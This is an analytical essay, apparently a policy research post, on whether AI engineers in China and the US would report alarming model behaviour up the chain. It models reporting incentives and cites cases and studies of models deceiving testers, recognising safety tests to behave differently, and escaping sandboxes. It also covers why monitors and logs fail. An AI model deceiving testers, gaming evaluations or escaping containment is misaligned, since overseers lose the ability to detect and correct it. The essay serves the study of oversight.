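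In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley described a Chinese safety culture in which technological promise nearly always outweighs risk. She said Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them, and makes the public forget its disasters. About four in five Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with some 35% of Americans. Kelley doesn't consider this optimism dangerous in itself, but she doubts that the Chinese public will become warier of technology after hard lessons, as Americans did, while Chinese media never report such lessons.

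Chinese authorities harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS and COVID-19. Kelley concluded that a potential whistleblower in China expects a strong backlash and little effect. In the reporting model, this means a high M (the penalty for bringing bad news) and little hope of doing good to offset it.

Drexel's later *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) considers how diplomatic agreements, industry forums and each country's safety culture could shape catastrophic AI risks. He thinks China's deficient safety culture is probably the greatest danger, "despite the government's regulations". If he is right, rules that mention loss of control will change little, because the people who apply them will behave as before.

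Kelley's examples are mostly of people who warned the public or their friends, and a ruler might punish such warnings while still wanting to hear the same news privately. The grain reports and the hidden mine deaths are better evidence for her view, because in those cases the news didn't reach those higher up. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published accounts of their own models misbehaving, which we wouldn't expect if bad news were simply suppressed.

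### Why a worried leadership might hear the truth

An engineer who reports that a model escaped its test environment would confirm a danger that the leadership itself has described, whereas a county that reported a poor harvest in 1959 contradicted what the leadership had announced. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called in September for particular vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside.

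Beijing has also shown that it will accept delay. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, so an engineer could reasonably hope that a serious warning would lead to action.

A state programme could adopt the features that helped Stalin and Mao get reliable news of their bombs, which were few layers between the scientists and the ruler and some independent check on results. Sensors could do part of the checking, as the automated air monitors did. In the chain model, if two levels each pass on 80% of problems, 64% reach the ruler, compared with about 15% through a company and its regulators.

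But a secret programme would lose the outsiders who can now download and test Chinese models. If outsiders found half of the problems detectable from the weights, they and the company route together would alert the leadership to about 58% of those problems, nearly as many as the secret programme's short chain would. If they found only a fifth, the total would be about 32%, and the secret programme would do much better. In neither case would the secret programme be better at informing the public.

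The comparison with the bomb also fails because an AI model can't be tested in the same way. An explosion showed Stalin whether his physicists had told the truth about the weapon he wanted. A demonstration of a powerful model would show Xi that it was capable, which its developers would gladly tell him anyway, but not whether it had deceived them in training. Since early 2026 the government has also pressed every industry to adopt AI. A programme's managers would have to guess whether their superiors cared more about control or speed, and those superiors would notice a delay much more easily than a risk.

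### Why the type of government might not matter

The American incidents of 2026 support a less political explanation for engineers' silence. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that fear kept them quiet. Engineers in a race know that reporting a problem may delay their team by a week and help a competitor. In a secret project, people who hold different pieces of evidence may not be allowed to compare them. Both problems would exist in an American government laboratory as well as a Chinese one.

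In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digitalised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that smoothly run organisations absorb errors internally, so failures can become less visible without becoming less common.

Niu presents the analysis as a check on whether the idea is plausible, and it is weak evidence for a claim about engineers. Capable governments may have fewer failures, and a failure that the public never hears of may still reach a minister.

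For behaviour that never leaves the laboratory, the secrecy argument and Drexel and Kelley's argument predict nearly the same thing in China but differ about America. The secrecy argument implies that American laboratories conceal about as much of this behaviour as Chinese ones, while Drexel and Kelley's implies that they conceal less. Outsiders can't easily find out which is right, because they see only what each laboratory chooses to publish. Politics clearly matters once an agent harms somebody outside the laboratory, because American victims can publicise the harm, while Chinese victims are expected to report it to the authorities.

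### Three findings

In the reporting model, an official does better to report than to conceal when

q × C + R > M.

The table uses the earlier values of C = 10 for the penalty for concealment and M = 3, with no reward for candour (R = 0). The values of q, the chance of discovery, are illustrative.

| Finding | q | q × C | Better choice | Reward needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a deceptive answer in an internal test | 0.03 | 0.3 | Conceal | 2.7 |
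| An agent escapes its sandbox but stays inside the company's systems | 0.25 | 2.5 | Conceal, narrowly | 0.5 |
| An agent escapes and damages another organisation | 0.9 | 9 | Report | None |

Perhaps three people have read a deceptive answer, and it sits in a file among thousands of ordinary ones. A contained escape leaves more traces, because it may trigger a firewall alert or crash a shared system, and staff from other teams will ask what happened. When an agent damages another organisation, that organisation has its own records and good reason to complain.

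A model's deceptive answer is the finding most likely to go unreported and the most useful as a warning. It may come months before any escape, when the developers could still easily retrain or abandon the model. Once a hospital's computers have failed, the authorities will probably hear about it from the hospital. The company can then explain the cause and help stop the damage, but its report comes too late to be a warning.

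M, the penalty for reporting, will differ among the people who handle a finding. An engineer who tells her team leader about a deceptive answer might face an M of only 1, and her colleagues' respect for a good catch might be worth 1 to her. Adding the 0.3 she already gains from reporting brings her benefit to 1.3, which is more than M, so she reports it. Her manager would have to tell a regulator and postpone a release. If his M is 5 and nobody will thank him, he won't pass the finding on. I therefore expect many engineers to report problems to their immediate superiors, as the RBMK reactor's engineers did in writing, and the leadership to hear little of it.

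### How a deceptive model differs from a bad harvest

Deception by an AI model is harder to identify than a famine or a reactor fault. Officials could weigh grain and count bodies, and the engineers who tested the control rods got a numerical result. A model that gives a suspicious answer may have lied, made an ordinary mistake or followed an odd instruction in the test. If, for example, five in every hundred suspicious answers reflect a real tendency to deceive, an engineer who dismisses them all as noise will be right 95% of the time.

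The ambiguity also lowers C, because investigators will find it hard to punish someone for hiding a danger if they can't prove he recognised it. If C falls from 10 to 4, an engineer with an M of 3 is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 75%.

Early AI failures, such as a model misleading its testers, also leave no victims to draw attention to them. By contrast, the Nandan mine flood had killed 81 miners when journalists exposed it, and a sick traveller in Thailand led officials in Beijing to change their minds about COVID-19.

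Few people could judge evidence of alarming behaviour even if they saw it, and most of them work for the developers. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, warned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, engineers would sometimes fail to report a problem because they did not know about it, and rewarding candour would not change that.

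### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models recognised a test and adjusted their answers. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are threatened. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the scores.

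To see how this affects a safety report, suppose that 20% of models would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches 90% of these if they don't recognise it and none if they do. A well-behaved model always passes. If a model recognises the test with probability r, one that would misbehave passes with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.1, and Bayes' rule gives the last column. The 20% is invented and is the same for every row, so the column shows how informative a pass is and doesn't rate the models' honesty.

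| Recognition rate | Model that scored it | Chance that a model which passes is a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None (for comparison) | 2% |
| 17% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% |
| 39% | GLM 5.1 | 10% |
| 60% | Kimi K2.6 | 14% |
| Nearly 80% | Claude 4.5 Opus | 17% |

At the highest rate, passing the test barely reduces the original 20%.

An American model scored highest, so this weakness isn't unique to Chinese models, although Neo's co-founder Clement Neo thinks Western laboratories have put more work into the problem. DeepSeek's low score is not very reassuring, because its written reasoning showed that it had noticed the scenario was fictional. The researchers thought it reasoned too poorly to act on this consistently, and more capable models have tended to score higher. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily have bad intentions and may behave well outside it. The scores also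 come from one small laboratory and cover models that companies have begun to replace.

In all the historical cases, somebody at the bottom knew the truth. In an AI programme, an engineer could run a test properly and report the pass honestly, and every superior could forward the report unchanged, but the leadership would still be wrong about the model if it behaved differently in use. China's content assessments before a model's launch also rest on the assumption that it will behave in use as it did in the test.

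### The engineers' own stake in survival

An engineer who hides signs that people are losing control of an AI system might share in the consequences, whereas a county official who hid a famine could expect to keep eating. Many Chinese specialists take the possibility of losing control seriously. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts that have continued for several years and cover loss of control, and it reports that many on both sides share similar concerns. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount in *Ahead of Beijing* that three American policy researchers travelled to China in spring 2026 to discuss the same danger. The participants in such talks are mostly scholars and policy experts, so their views are only a rough guide to what a model's developers think.

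The stake adds a term to the condition. If V is what the engineer would lose in a catastrophe and a is the chance that this one report prevents it, reporting is better when

q × C + R + a × V > M.

Suppose V is 1,000 and the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the deceptive answer is an early sign of a catastrophe. In the Chernobyl illustration, a warning led to a repair about 3% of the time, so *a* is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.0006. The left side is then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, well short of 3, so the engineer would not report. If superiors acted on half of the warnings they received, the 3% would become 16%, the left side would rise to about 3.5, and the engineer would report.

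Fear that the AI could kill them encourages engineers to report alarming behaviour mainly if they think somebody will listen. Kelley's point that speaking up has little effect is therefore as important as her point about punishment. Engineers have even less reason to report if they expect a colleague to do so first, or a laboratory abroad to build the same system anyway.

People who feel in danger can also warn someone other than their superiors, or leave. Li Wenliang warned his former classmates, and the American researchers who worried most about AI resigned or signed letters. A frightened engineer in a secret programme might quietly ask for a transfer.

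### Repeating what American executives say

China Daily's attack on the American calls for a slowdown was one of several. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". In December senior Chinese AI figures rejected the calls at the Hong Kong forum. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount".

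But Gao also said that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, objected to powerful figures with vested interests setting the pace of AI, but urged mandatory incident reporting in the same discussion. Even Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. All of them reject slowing down, but none denies that a model could become dangerous.

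An engineer could respond by reporting a failure without recommending that training stop. The Soviet letter of 1984 about the control rods took much the same form. The sentence "our model misled its testers" might have an M of 3, and adding "so we should stop training it" might double that. State media's attacks probably do more to soften warnings than to prevent them. A hostile manager could still quote the editorials against an engineer, and no public case shows how such a dispute would end.

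### What would make reporting more likely

The table applies four remedies to the two findings that people would otherwise conceal. Each cell compares q × C with M. The size of each remedy's effect is a guess.

| Remedy | Deceptive answer | Contained escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 against 3: conceal | 2.5 against 3: conceal |
| Automatic logs sent to the centre (q becomes 0.2 and 0.8) | 2 against 3: conceal | 8 against 3: report |
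| Outside evaluators who see training records (q becomes 0.4 and 0.5) | 4 against 3: report | 5 against 3: report |
| Protected reporting line (M becomes 1.5) | 0.3 against 1.5: conceal | 2.5 against 1.5: report |
| Lighter penalties for prompt reports (M becomes 2) | 0.3 against 2: conceal | 2.5 against 2: report |
| Logs and a protected line together | 2 against 1.5: report | 8 against 1.5: report |

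Other guesses would change some of the cells, but the result for the deceptive answer is fairly robust. Lowering M does little to get it reported, because almost nobody would discover the concealment, so the penalty for speaking would have to fall nearly to zero as well.

Automatic logs work best for escapes, which leave a record of connections and commands. They show what a model did but give much less evidence of why. The number of records is also a problem, because when alarming behaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make this point about police systems that search for rare dissidents. If one run in 10,000 contains alarming behaviour and a monitor is 99% accurate, a million runs produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The centre would need people who could tell them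 apart, and copies of the logs that neither the developer nor the agent could alter.

Officials can also corrupt an automated system. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their COVID-19 health codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance.

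Outside evaluators could help most with a model's deceptive answers, but only if they see its training records as well as the finished model. They would also need to be accountable to someone who doesn't profit from its release. China has experts with the standing to take a warning to senior leaders. The Carnegie Endowment notes that CnAISDA, the country's AI safety association, is also meant to advise the government, which gives members such as Xue Lan and Andrew Yao a formal platform. But these experts can pass on only what a developer or tester has shown them.

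A protected reporting line has to safeguard the engineer's job as well as his name, because the company may guess who called. Compulsory reporting might work better. If everyone on a team has to record suspicious behaviour, an engineer who does so has not chosen to make trouble, and M falls even without anonymity. Gong's proposal for mandatory reporting would have this advantage if it applied inside companies.

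If prompt reports earn lighter penalties, the programme has to decide when the reporting period begins. An engineer may see an odd answer in March and understand it only in June. Counting from March would give people who understood late a reason to stay silent, but counting from June would let people who delayed claim they had only just understood. Reliably dated logs would narrow the dispute.

Niu also proposes separating the people who improve a system's scores from those who judge whether it is safe. The Soviet Union did not do this for the RBMK reactor, so the designers assessed their own control rods.

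### AI tools and a ruler's illusions

A ruler who distrusts his officials might hope to replace them with software that reads everything. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, warned that this could leave him worse informed. According to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". Farrell and colleagues think that much of the bias would be invisible to the people at the top and therefore hard for them to correct.

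Suppose that 10% of a programme's test runs show alarming behaviour, but staff hide seven in ten of these by recording them as normal. An AI tool that analyses the records will estimate a rate of 3%. The range of uncertainty around that estimate will be about 2% to 4% with 1,000 runs, and 2.7% to 3.3% with 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian fear that leaders will mistake this kind of precision for knowledge.

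Language models add to the problem because they tend to agree with what a user already believes. Niu compares them with the court of Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Zhao later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, and the rest learned to fear him. Training on human approval can produce the same habit of agreement in a language model without any threat. A leader who asks a model whether the programme is safe, and makes clear which answer he hopes for, may well get that answer. If the programme uses its own model to summarise its safety reports, the model will be selecting the evidence about its own safety.

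The warning applies less where raw records exist and officials can't edit them. Provincial governments lacked the staff to search social media for complaints that a prefecture had left out of its reports. Software could do that job and could search an AI agent's logs in the same way, but it can't recover a test result that nobody wrote down.

### The US–China incident channel

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round had taken place in September as part of the existing trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it.

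Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The published terms do not define an incident or specify who will answer at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

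Officials in Beijing can tell US officials only about the problems they have heard of. In the earlier illustration, the leadership learns of about 15% of the problems that arise inside a company. If it shared half of those, US officials would hear of fewer than 8%. An engineer, a manager or a provincial office might keep a problem from reaching the leadership, and the leadership might then choose not to share it through the channel.

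If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power company and the developer hid it, Washington would ask whether this was an attack, and Beijing, unaware of the break-in, would sincerely deny any involvement. That mistaken denial, though honest, would make Beijing's next one harder to believe. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

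An American complaint with technical evidence would also alert Beijing to an escape that a Chinese company had concealed, much as the patient in Thailand alerted it to the spread of COVID-19. The channel might be most valuable to Beijing as a source of news about Chinese developers. Washington could use it the same way, because American companies have hidden or missed incidents too.

Progress since September has been slow. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Taiwan's United Daily News had reported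 that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether that happened. In December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear.

Gong told the Hong Kong forum that China and the United States should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. Both countries' rules define most reportable incidents by the damage they cause. If the two governments adopted those definitions, they would mainly tell each other about escapes that had already hurt somebody, and would not have to report a model that had deceived its testers.
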